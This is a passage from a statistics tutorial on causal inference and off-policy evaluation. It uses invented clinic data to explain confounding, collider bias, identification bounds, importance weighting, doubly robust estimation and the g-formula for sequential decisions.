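The top four rows describe everything in the file, and they are the same for both clinics. Any method that uses only the file therefore behaves the same way at both, however many records the file contains. If it concludes with probability p that treatment helps, it is wrong with probability 1 − p at the first clinic and p at the second, so at one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A method that estimates the size of the effect has an average error of at least 0.20 at one of the clinics, because the two true effects are 0.40 apart.

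The analyst needs information from outside the file, such as the severity column or the knowledge that these doctors don't choose treatments at random. If she knew only that the choices weren't random, she could tell that the raw comparison is unsafe, but she couldn't calculate the +0.20. When there is hidden confounding, she can sometimes compute a range or use other variables, as a later section explains.

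### Which variables to adjust for

Real files may have hundreds of columns. To choose which ones to adjust for, an analyst can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's *back-door criterion*. A back-door path is a path between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Under the criterion, as stated in *Confounder Selection* (2022), a set of variables fixed before the action is enough to control for confounding if it blocks every back-door path. In the clinic example, the only such path is treatment ← severity → recovery, and adjusting for severity blocks it.

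Adjusting for more variables can open a blocked path. A *collider* is a variable that two arrows on the path point into. It blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it or for something it causes.

In another invented clinic, half the patients live far away and, independently, half are frail. The treatment needs daily visits, so doctors give it to 80% of those who live nearby and 20% of those who live far away. Frail patients recover with probability 0.3 and the others with probability 0.7, whether or not they are treated. Treated and untreated patients both recover half the time, so the raw comparison is correct. Everyone who lives far away or is frail uses the clinic's transport service, and the file records this. Among transport users, 37% of treated patients recover and 48% of untreated ones. Among the rest, both figures are 70%. Averaging the differences over the two groups, weighted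 by size, makes the treatment seem to lower recovery by about 8 percentage points.

This happens because a treated transport user probably lives nearby, and someone who lives nearby uses the service only if she is frail. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example with the same graph, taken from earlier work by Pearl and others. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) gives two solutions. Applied here, they are to stop adjusting for transport, or to adjust for distance, frailty or both as well.

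Colliders also cause bias in real research. *Regression and Causality* (2020) reports that several epidemiological studies linked heavier smoking to a *lower* risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that adjustment for a collider can explain this finding. Still, many statisticians adjust for every variable recorded before treatment. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) acknowledges that this can introduce bias but says the size of the bias is debated. The transport example relies on strong links at every step, and weaker links would cause less bias. Failing to adjust for a real confounder, such as severity, is usually a more serious mistake than adjusting for a collider.

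*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) warns against adjusting for strong predictors of the treatment when some hidden confounding remains. If a variable affects only who gets treated, the variation it causes in treatment doesn't bias the estimate. Adjusting for it removes that variation, so a larger share of the remaining variation comes from the hidden confounder.

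Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can also cause bias. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) shows that this happens when the variable is a common effect of treatment and outcome. In the clinic, early discharge could be such a variable. It would predict recovery very well, so a program that selects columns by predictive power might pick it. The analyst has to know which columns describe events before the treatment and how the doctors made their decisions, and can't learn either from the correlations in the file.

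### When the old policy never took the action

Now suppose the records include severity, but the doctors treated every severe patient, so nobody has seen how severe patients do without treatment. If q is their unknown recovery rate without treatment, the value of treating no one is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Economists call such limits *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski. More records from the same doctors would not narrow them.

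*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that actions the doctors rarely took make estimates noisy but still leave one correct answer, while actions they had zero probability of taking leave only bounds on the answer.

Ordinary methods can hide the gap. Tanaka and colleagues show that basic importance weighting, covered in the next section, in effect counts the outcome of a never-taken action as zero. Here it would return 0.4, the bottom of the range, without warning. If the analyst instead drops the severe patients and rescales, she gets 0.8, the value for mild patients only. Li's software avoids both errors by reporting that the value is not identified.

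The range does not apply to policies that treat every severe patient, so treating everyone still has a value of 0.70 and treating only severe patients still has a value of 0.65. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that overlap with the particular target policy is sufficient for an unbiased estimate.

Some comparisons also survive when neither value does. "Treat no one" lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and "treat only mild patients" between 0.45 and 0.95. Both leave severe patients untreated, so q cancels and the difference is exactly 0.05. Li proves that two policies have an identified difference for all bounded outcomes only if they give the same probability to every action the old policy never took. Otherwise the width of the range is

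W = (u − l) · E[ Σ |π(a|X) − π′(a|X)| ],

where the sum runs over the never-taken actions, π and π′ are the two policies, and outcomes lie between l and u. For treating everyone against treating no one, W = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the effect lies between −0.20 and +0.30. Identification doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, however. In Li's five tests on public tool-calling data with missing actions, a rule that kept the old choice wherever the evidence was missing made the difference identifiable every time, but the margin of error was too wide to certify an improvement in any of them.

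Assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. If untreated severe patients recover no more often than untreated mild ones, q is at most 0.8 and the effect lies between −0.10 and +0.30. Few doctors would object to that assumption, but the range still includes both harm and benefit, so it doesn't settle whether to treat. Assuming that treatment never lowers severe patients' recovery rate gives a range from +0.05 to +0.30, which favors treatment, but whether treatment lowers that rate is what we need to find out.

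Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, assume smoothness instead, meaning that patients with similar contexts have similar average outcomes. The average outcome μ satisfies |μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is a distance between contexts and L is a number the analyst chooses. Suppose the clinic scores severity from 0 to 10, every patient above 5 is treated, and untreated patients at 5 recover with probability 0.6. If that probability changes by at most 0.1 per point, untreated patients at 7 would recover with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and those at 9 with probability between 0.2 and 1. The lower limit at a point x without overlap is the largest value of μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′) over the contexts x′ with overlap. Contexts without overlap never tighten each other's limits, so this formula is enough and no large optimisation is needed.

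Khan and colleagues tried this on an hour of Yahoo news data. They kept only the visits consistent with a logging policy that never showed some users certain articles, then evaluated policies that would show some of those articles to those users. With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds when 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did. Plain model predictions overestimated the policies' values.

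The result depends on L, which the data can only partly check. In Khan and colleagues' tests on a yeast dataset, the records eventually contradicted a value of L that was too small. With L = 2, the contradiction rarely appeared at 5,000 records, where 86% of the ranges contained the true value to within 0.01. At 10,000 records, it appeared in about nine cases out of ten. Such a contradiction can come only from contexts where the action occurred, so the records cannot rule out a sudden change outside those contexts. Khan and colleagues also warn that the method converges slowly when contexts have many dimensions.

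### Logging policies that leave nothing to chance

Many systems always choose the same action in the same context. Tanaka and colleagues explain that large ranking systems often do so because choosing randomly among so many items is inefficient and risky. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive pre-trial risk scores computed by fixed rules. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses a randomized trial from there, but the trial randomized only whether a judge saw the scores. The fixed rules could not have given any case a different recommendation, so the study extrapolates cautiously and looks for new rules that are no worse than the old ones.

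A sharp cut-off still provides some evidence. If the clinic treats everyone with a severity score of 5 or more, patients at 4.9 and 5.1 are nearly alike but get different care. Economists call this idea regression discontinuity, and Narita and colleagues use it for off-policy evaluation. They average the logging policy's probabilities over a small neighbourhood of each context, then let the neighbourhood shrink. Inside a region where everyone gets the same treatment, the average tends to 0 or 1, but on a smooth boundary between two such regions it tends to 1/2. If average outcomes under each treatment vary continuously there, the records identify the treatment effect on the boundary.

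Evaluating an arbitrary policy requires the much stronger assumption that the difference in average outcome between two actions is the same in every context. This assumption fails in the original clinic. If the doctors had treated all severe patients, an analyst could measure an effect of 0.1 on mild patients, apply it to severe ones and put their untreated recovery rate at 0.4. She would then estimate the overall recovery rate without treatment at 0.60, when the true rate is 0.50. Without the assumption, the method gives the effect only for people at the cut-off, which is enough to evaluate a small shift in it.

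Narita and colleagues applied it to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace. Mercari used a model to predict how much a coupon would affect each new customer who hadn't yet bought anything, and recommended coupons for the top 80%. Customers recommended for a coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, probably because the model favoured people who were unlikely to buy. Near the cut-off, however, the estimated effect was positive, between 35% and 92% of average spending depending on the size of the neighbourhood.

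Mercari takes 10% of each sale, so more coupons pay off if each extra dollar of discount brings in over ten dollars of purchases. The five estimates ran from about 80 to 134 dollars, but they are very noisy, and only two are more than two standard errors above ten. They are fair evidence for lowering the cut-off slightly, but provide little information about customers far below it.

Other methods use other sources of variation. Tanaka and colleagues use clicks, which remain partly random even when the ranking is fixed. In their toy example, users click on an item with probability 0.2 under the old ranking and 0.48 under the new policy, so each purchase after such a click gets a weight of 2.4. The method assumes that what a user does after clicking doesn't depend on the other items shown, and it can't help with an item that nobody could have clicked. Tamano uses contexts from earlier visits,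 since patients who looked alike last month may receive different treatments today. That method needs either a correct outcome model or one whose errors don't depend on today's context once the earlier context and the action are known.

When the aim is to find a good policy, the learner can also avoid the gap in the records. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) compares restricting the actions, extrapolating the outcomes and restricting the set of policies, and finds the last particularly effective. But a better policy may lie outside the restricted set.

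### Answer, give a range, or refuse

1. Write down the policy, the outcome and the people it will apply to. If the logged action isn't the one the policy would take, or if one person's action affects another's outcome, redefine the action or the unit. If that is impossible, refuse.
2. Ask whoever ran the old policy what they looked at, draw the graph, and find recorded variables that block every back-door path. If there are none, don't give a single figure from these records without further assumptions or data.
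3. Check that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take, in each context. When comparing two policies, check only where they differ. If the check succeeds, give an answer with its margin of error.
4. If it fails, compute the range without extra assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes it. Give the range if every value in it leads to the same decision. Otherwise refuse to recommend either option and name the missing evidence. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that a failure of identification can show where an experiment is necessary. At the clinic that treats every severe patient, the missing evidence is how severe patients fare untreated, which might come from another hospital or an old trial.

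## Estimating the effect of a single decision

The clinic's full file meets the conditions of the previous section, so with unlimited records any sound method would estimate the value of treating everyone as 0.70. Real files are finite, and methods differ in how large their errors are. An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average estimate over many files of the same kind and the true value. Its *variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one file to the next.

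### Predicting outcomes with a model

The analyst can fit a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the average outcome of each action in each context. She then averages its predictions over the recorded contexts and the target policy's actions:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) r̂(Xᵢ, a).

Machine-learning researchers call this the *direct method*, and statisticians call it regression adjustment. In the clinic, she can build the model by counting, as in the previous section, which gives an estimate of 0.70.

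Counting works because there are only two kinds of patient. With hundreds of columns, almost every patient is unique, and the analyst has to assume how recovery depends on treatment and the other columns. Suppose she fits a linear regression in which treatment adds the same amount to everyone's chance of recovery. Least squares estimates that amount as 0.20 and predicts recovery rates of 0.99 for treated mild patients and 0.49 for treated severe ones. Averaging the two gives her an estimate of 0.74, and more records won't correct it.

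This regression is accurate to within 0.01 for the two common groups, treated severe patients and untreated mild ones, but off by 0.09 for the two rare groups. Treating everyone means treating every mild patient, so the estimate depends heavily on one of the bad predictions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe this as the method's typical weakness, because the analyst usually fits the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate where accuracy isn't needed to evaluate that policy.

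### Weighting the records

*Importance weighting*, also called inverse propensity scoring, needs no outcome model. The analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by its importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's, and takes the average:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ|Xᵢ).

The doctors treated one mild patient in ten, so each treated mild patient represents ten mild patients and gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Untreated patients get a weight of zero because the target policy treats everyone. The weighted recoveries are 45 × 10 = 450 for mild patients and 225/0.9 = 250 for severe patients. The estimated recovery rate under the target policy is therefore 700/1,000 = 0.70.

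The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and overlap holds. Context x and action a appear together in the log with probability P(x)π₀(a|x). Multiplying by the weight π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) cancels π₀ and leaves P(x)π(a|x), the probability of the same pair under the target policy.

But a few records with large weights can largely determine the estimate. Suppose that by chance the doctors treat 60 of the 500 mild patients instead of 50, and 54 of those 60 recover. Their recovery rate is still 90%, but the estimate becomes (540 + 250)/1,000 = 0.79. In a file of only ten patients, two treated mild patients who recover raise the estimated recovery rate to at least 200%.

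The variance contributed by one record is the average of w²R² minus the square of the policy's value. Treated mild patients contribute 4.50 to that average and treated severe patients contribute 0.28, so the variance is 4.78 − 0.49 = 4.29. If the clinic treated everyone and recorded the results, the variance per record would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Weighted records therefore have about twenty times the variance, and 10,000 of them are about as informative as 490 patients treated under the new policy.

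Estimated propensities may give a more precise estimate than the true ones. If the doctors happened to treat 60 of 500 mild patients, the estimated propensity is 0.12 and the weight is 8.33. The 54 recoveries then contribute 450, and the estimate returns to 0.70. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) cites earlier results that weighting with suitable estimated propensities achieves the best possible precision in large samples, while weighting with the true ones does not. Those results assume that the analyst can learn the average outcomes from the recorded features.

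### Dividing by the total weight

The weights should average 1, but in any particular file they may not. With 60 treated mild patients, they add up to 600 + 500 = 1,100 for 1,000 records. *Self-normalised weighting* divides by that total instead of by the number of records:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The unlucky file now gives 790/1,100 = 0.72 instead of 0.79. The estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, so it cannot produce a recovery rate of 200%. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of records grows. In the clinic, its variance per record is about 0.81 in large files, less than a fifth of the variance with plain weighting.

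*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) reports that self-normalising worked better in practice than alternatives such as capping the weights. But in synthetic tests in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and occasionally increased it slightly. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that keeps the estimate bounded and reports that it outperforms self-normalised weighting, particularly when the model of the logging policy is wrong.

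Dividing by the total weight can also hide missing data. It amounts to the rescaling that gave the misleading 0.8 at the clinic that treats every severe patient. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how a program that searches for a high-scoring policy can exploit this. The program can move its policy towards actions outside the log's range, which shrinks the total weight and raises the score without any evidence that the policy is better.

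### Correcting the model with the weights

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|Xᵢ) r̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

The first term is the direct method, and the second is the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions. Statisticians had used the idea for decades before *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits.

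Suppose the analyst's outcome model is badly wrong and predicts a 0.54 chance of recovery for every treated patient. Among the 50 treated mild patients, the model predicts 27 recoveries but 45 occur, 18 more than predicted. Among the 450 treated severe patients, it predicts 243 but 225 occur, 18 fewer than predicted. With correct weights, the correction is (18 × 10 − 18 × 1.11)/1,000 = 0.16, which raises the estimate from 0.54 to 0.70.

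Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes that the doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2. The model predicts 45 and 225 recoveries, as many as occurred. The weighted errors therefore add up to zero, and the estimate stays at 0.70.

| Outcome model | Propensities | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
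| Correct | Correct | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.54 for everyone | Correct | 0.54 | +0.16 | 0.70 |
| Correct | 0.5 for everyone | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.54 for everyone | 0.5 for everyone | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

When both are wrong, the excess of 18 and the shortfall of 18 get the same weight and cancel, so the estimator returns the 0.54 of the raw comparison. Dudík and colleagues derive the general formula for fixed models:

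bias = E[(1 − ϱ)Δ].

Here Δ is the outcome model's error, ϱ is the true propensity divided by the assumed one, and the average is over the target policy's contexts and actions. The product (1 − ϱ)Δ is 0.8 × (−0.36) = −0.288 for mild patients and (−0.8) × 0.04 = −0.032 for severe patients, and its average is −0.16.

Because the errors in the outcome model and the propensities multiply, the bias is small when both are small. If the outcome model is off by 0.05 and the propensities by 10%, the bias is at most 0.005. But if the assumed propensity is less than half the true one, the correction overshoots so much that the estimate is worse than the outcome model's alone. For example, if the analyst uses a propensity of 0.04 for the mild patients when the true value is 0.1, a model error of −0.10 for those patients becomes an error of +0.15.

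A doubly robust estimator therefore needs only either the propensities or the outcome model to be correct. It does not protect against hidden confounding, which makes both wrong. If overlap fails, the estimator has no records with which to correct the outcome model for the missing actions, and Tamano notes that its bias then depends on the model's errors for those actions.

The formula assumes that the outcome model was fixed before the analyst looked at the evaluation records. She can meet this condition by fitting the model on half of the records and applying it to the other half. If she uses the same records for both, a flexible model may fit the noise in the records used to detect its errors.

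### How precise each method is

The standard error is the square root of the variance per record divided by the number of records. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of their average. For treating everyone, with 10,000 records and correct propensities:

| Method | Variance per record | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 4.29 | 0.021 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.54 for everyone | 1.21 | 0.011 |
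| Self-normalised weighting (approximate) | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 0.63 | 0.008 |
| Running the policy on 10,000 new patients | 0.21 | 0.005 |

Plain weighting gives 0.70 plus or minus about 0.04, and a doubly robust estimate with a good model gives 0.70 plus or minus about 0.016. Even the constant model, which predicts recovery rates badly, cuts the variance by more than two thirds. This is because plain weighting is the doubly robust estimator with a model that always predicts zero, and the constant is much closer to the recovery rates than zero is.

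A formula from Dudík and colleagues splits the variance into three parts. Differences between mild and severe patients contribute 0.04. Randomness in whether a given patient recovers contributes 0.59 after the weights magnify it. In plain weighting, the remaining 3.66 comes from chance in which patients the doctors treated. A correct outcome model removes the third part but doesn't reduce the other two.

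These margins assume that the estimates follow a bell curve, which requires enough records with large weights. According to *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), this assumption probably fails when the largest inverse propensities are very big relative to the number of records, as with advertising banners that have four or more slots.

Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public classification datasets, with between 214 and 20,000 examples. They treated each possible label as an action, picked one at random for each example and revealed only whether that label was right. They knew the true labels, so they could calculate each target policy's real error rate. Over 500 repetitions, a linear outcome model was heavily biased, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error.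 This test suits weighting, because the propensities were known exactly and no label was rare in the log. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues found the doubly robust estimator generally highly competitive but sometimes substantially worse than the outcome model alone.

They also prove a limit on how accurate any estimator can be. If contexts vary continuously, so that no two patients are alike, and nothing is known about how outcomes depend on context, the worst-case error of every method grows with the average squared weight. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator already match this limit up to a constant factor. The constant is large, and a reasonable outcome model still helps a great deal in ordinary cases, as the table shows. But an analyst who wants a guarantee of much better precision has to make an assumption, such as one about how outcomes depend on context.

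### When a few weights are very large

*Clipping* replaces any weight above a limit M with M. With M = 5, treated mild patients count five times instead of ten, and the clinic's estimate falls to (225 + 250)/1,000 = 0.475. The variance per record drops from 4.29 to 1.18, but clipping introduces a bias of −0.225 that more records do not reduce. Clipping at 5 therefore lowers the average squared error only when there are fewer than about 60 patients. Clipping works well only when the clipped records contribute little to the policy's value, but in the clinic they contribute most of it.

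*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) suggests starting with M near the largest recorded propensity divided by the smallest. In the clinic, that gives M = 9 and an estimate of 0.655. Clipping distorts the estimate less in a doubly robust estimator, because the outcome model makes up for some of the weight lost to clipping. With M = 5, the estimate is 0.61 instead of 0.475 when using the constant model of 0.54, and 0.70 when using a correct model.

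Another remedy is to use the weights where they are small and the outcome model where the weights are large. *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching* (2021) describes this rule, which Wang and colleagues introduced as SWITCH. With a threshold of 5, weighting handles the severe patients and contributes 0.25 to the estimate, and the outcome model handles the mild ones. A correct model contributes 0.45, for a total of 0.70, while the constant model contributes 0.27, for a total of 0.52. Switching therefore assumes that the model is accurate for the cases where the log has the fewest records to fit it.

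Wang and colleagues report that SWITCH often had errors orders of magnitude smaller than earlier methods on classification data, and prove that its worst-case error is no larger than that of weighting or the doubly robust estimator. For problems without contexts, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that a switching estimator is optimal in the worst case up to a constant factor. With enough data, this estimator becomes plain weighting, so it uses the reward model only when data are limited.

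Large weights also cause trouble when a company pools logs from several old policies. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two records, one from a policy close to the target and one from a policy far from it. The average of the two weighted outcomes has a variance of 64.27. Discarding the record from the distant policy reduces the variance to 4.27, because that record can have a weight large enough to obscure the information in the other. The paper proposes giving less influence to logs from policies unlike the target, which generalises discarding data and keeps the estimate unbiased.

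### When there are thousands of actions

A news site's log can cover all 1,000 of its articles and still produce unusable weights. Suppose the site picks each article with equal probability, and the target policy always shows one particular article. Only about one record in a thousand is relevant, and that record has a weight of 1,000. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) still lists the combination of many actions and a small log as a serious problem for weighting methods.

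To avoid large weights, Saito and Joachims base each weight on a feature of the action instead of the action itself. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, writes the weight as π(h(A)|X)/π₀(h(A)|X), where h(A) is the group the action belongs to. If the 1,000 articles fall into ten equal categories, one record in ten is relevant and has a weight of only 10. The method assumes that the category captures everything about the article that affects clicks. If the chosen article would draw clicks from 6% of visitors but its category averages 3%, the estimate will converge to 3%. Finer groups reduce this bias but increase the weights.

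*Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* introduces an estimator that weights each record by how much more common its outcome would be under the target policy. In the clinic, 64% of patients recover under the doctors' policy and 70% would if everyone got treatment. Each recovery therefore gets a weight of 0.70/0.64 = 1.09, and the variance per record falls to 0.28. The paper proves that when the weights are known exactly, this estimator never has higher variance than importance weighting or the feature-based method, though it can have higher variance than the doubly robust estimator. It also reports better overall accuracy than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

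The analyst can't know the 1.09 without knowing the 0.70, so she has to estimate it. The paper does this by regressing the ordinary weights on the outcomes in a separate set of training records. With only two possible outcomes, this gains nothing by itself. The average weight among the clinic's 640 recovered patients is 700/640 = 1.09, and multiplying it by the 64% who recovered gives the ordinary weighted estimate again, with the same noise. Using separate training records only moves the noise into the training set. The method helps more when outcomes take many values and the regression can smooth across them, or when there are plenty of training records, but it then assumes that the regression is accurate.

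An outcome model can also share information across actions. Aouali's version models each action's parameters as variations on a few hidden common factors, so data on similar actions helps estimate the effect of a rarely chosen one. In his experiments, its advantage over models that learn each action separately grew with the number of actions. The approach assumes that the factors describe real similarities between actions.

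### Why the winning policy disappoints

An estimate that is unbiased for a policy chosen in advance is too high on average for a policy chosen because it scored highest. Suppose the clinic scores 100 new policies that are all exactly as good as the doctors' present one, with a value of 0.64, and each score has an independent error with a standard error of 0.02. The top score will average about 0.69, and the apparent gain of 0.05 is due entirely to chance. Scores from one log usually have related errors, which reduces this bias, while searching millions of policies by computer increases it.

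The noisiest scores are the most likely to be much too high by chance, and they tend to belong to the policies least like the logging policy. In a clinic file of only 200 patients, for example, the score for treating only severe patients has a standard error of 0.04, because the doctors mostly do this already. The score for treating only mild patients has a standard error of 0.16. The true value of the first policy is 0.65, and that of the second is 0.55, which is worse than present practice. The second policy still gets the higher score in about a quarter of such files.

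Swaminathan and Joachims respond by penalising noisy scores. In terms of rewards, their learner picks the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(π)/n),

where V̂ is the clipped weighted estimate, Var is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the clinic would prefer the worse policy in only about 6% of files.

The rule comes from a bound on the true loss that holds, with high probability, for every policy in the class at once. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it therefore also holds for the policy that is selected. Ignoring constants, *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) states that the true loss is at most the estimated loss plus terms of order √(Var · C/n) and C/n, where C measures how rich the class of policies is. These terms grow with the class because a larger class is more likely to contain a policy that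 looks good by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims report substantially better results than with earlier methods on several text and image labelling tasks, where each item can have many labels.

The sign of the outcome also matters. If the clinic minimises a weighted count of failures, a policy whose actions never occur in the log gets a perfect score of zero, with no variance to penalise. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by shifting all losses to lie between −1 and 0, which makes zero the worst possible score.

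Penalising noisy scores can lead a clinic to choose the worse policy. Treating everyone has a higher recovery rate than treating only severe patients, 0.70 against 0.65, but its score is much noisier. At typical scores and with λ = 1, the penalised rule selects treating only severe patients until the file has about 930 records. A clinic with fewer records would give up five recoveries per hundred patients for protection against a bad choice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad choice would be. The clinic can also score the selected policy again on records not used to select it.

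Later methods build the pessimism into the weights. Aouali and his co-authors replace each weighted outcome wR with log(1 + λwR)/λ, which barely changes small values and shrinks large ones smoothly. With λ = 0.1, a recovered mild patient counts 6.9 times instead of ten. But Aouali argues that with very many actions, optimising the score becomes a bigger obstacle than estimating it accurately. The score has many flat regions and local maxima, so a learning algorithm gets stuck long before it finds the best-scoring policy. On datasets with up to a million actions, he found that simpler objectives based on a weighted log-likelihood consistently led to better policies. These objectives estimate a policy's value less accurately but are easier to optimise.

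## Estimating the effect of a sequence of decisions

Doctors make many treatment decisions for a patient in intensive care, and each treatment changes the condition they consider when choosing the next one. Researchers call the ordered record of one patient's contexts, actions and outcomes a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it the *horizon*. The severity of a patient's illness on the second day is both a confounder for that day's treatment and a result of the first day's treatment, so ordinary adjustment fails.

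### A clinic with two decisions

Suppose every patient now arrives severe, and the clinic decides twice whether to treat. Early treatment makes a patient mild by step two with probability 0.6, compared with 0.2 without it. Recovery then follows the original table. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 if they get late treatment and 0.8 if they don't, while severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if they get it and 0.2 if they don't.

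- Always treating: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- Late treatment only: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- Early treatment only: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
- Never treating: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If everybody gets late treatment, early treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.74 − 0.58 = 0.16. This is because early treatment makes an extra 40% of patients mild, and under late treatment the recovery rate is 0.4 higher for mild patients than for severe ones.

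Now suppose the clinic tosses a coin to decide on early treatment, and at step two the doctors follow their usual rule, treating one in ten mild patients and nine in ten severe ones. A typical file of 1,000 patients looks like this:

| Early treatment | Severity at step two | Late treatment | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mild | Yes | 30 | 27 |
| Yes | Mild | No | 270 | 216 |
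| Yes | Severe | Yes | 180 | 90 |
| Yes | Severe | No | 20 | 4 |
| No | Mild | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| No | Mild | No | 90 | 72 |
| No | Severe | Yes | 360 | 180 |
| No | Severe | No | 40 | 8 |

An analyst who regresses recovery on both treatments and step-two severity will estimate that early treatment has no effect. Among mild patients who received late treatment, for example, 90% recovered whether they had early treatment (27 of 30) or not (9 of 10). Recovery rates also match within the other groups. Early treatment works entirely by reducing step-two severity, and the regression misses this effect because it compares only patients of equal severity.

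Leaving severity out doesn't help. Among patients who got late treatment, 117 of 210 recovered with early treatment (56%) and 189 of 370 without it (51%), a difference of about 0.05 instead of 0.16. Doctors gave late treatment mostly to patients who were still severe, so this comparison leaves out most of the patients whom early treatment had already helped. The error is even larger when comparing whole strategies, which is also confounded because the coin toss protects only the first decision. Of the patients who got both treatments, 56% recovered, compared with 62% of those who got neither, so never treating looks better than always treating, when it is really worse by 0.42.

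Epidemiologists call this pattern *treatment-confounder feedback*. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts both whether she gets the drug and how long she survives, and earlier doses affect the count.

Adjustment can hide the effect, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that conditioning on such a variable can also introduce collider bias. Suppose half the clinic's patients have an unrecorded frailty. With early treatment, 90% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones are mild at step two. Without it, 40% of robust patients and no frail ones are, so the averages are still 0.6 and 0.2. Among patients who are severe at step two, 88% of those treated early are frail, compared with 63% of the others. Among mild patients,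 the figures are 25% and zero. If frail patients also recover less often than robust patients of the same severity, the regression may make early treatment look harmful.

### The g-formula

The remedy is the *g-formula*, which the University of Oxford's *Chapter 24 Time-varying confounding* traces to work by James Robins in 1986. The analyst compares patients with and without late treatment who had the same severity at step two, then averages over the mix of severities that the early treatment would produce, instead of holding severity fixed.

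Let X₁ and A₁ be the context and action at step one, X₂ and A₂ those at step two, and R the final outcome. X₂(a₁) is the context a patient would have at step two after action a₁, and R(a₁, a₂) is her outcome after both actions. Consistency now means that X₂ = X₂(A₁) and R = R(A₁, A₂). No hidden confounding becomes two conditions:

- {X₂(a₁), R(a₁, a₂)} ⫫ A₁ | X₁
- R(a₁, a₂) ⫫ A₂ | X₁, A₁ = a₁, X₂

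At each step, given everything on file up to then, the doctors' choice carries no further information about what would happen under any given course of treatment. Rawat uses the statistical term for this, sequential exchangeability. Sequential overlap requires that, after any history the target policy could produce, the logging policy sometimes took each action the target policy might take next.

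For a fixed pair of actions, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Average over first contexts: E[R(a₁, a₂)] = Σ P(x₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁].
2. By the condition for step one, restrict the inner average to patients who got a₁. It becomes E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁, a₁].
3. Split these patients by their context at step two: Σ P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁, a₁, x₂].
4. By the condition for step two, restrict the new inner average to patients who also got a₂.
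5. By consistency, replace R(a₁, a₂) with the recorded outcome R.

To get the value of a policy, multiply by its action probabilities and sum over the actions as well:

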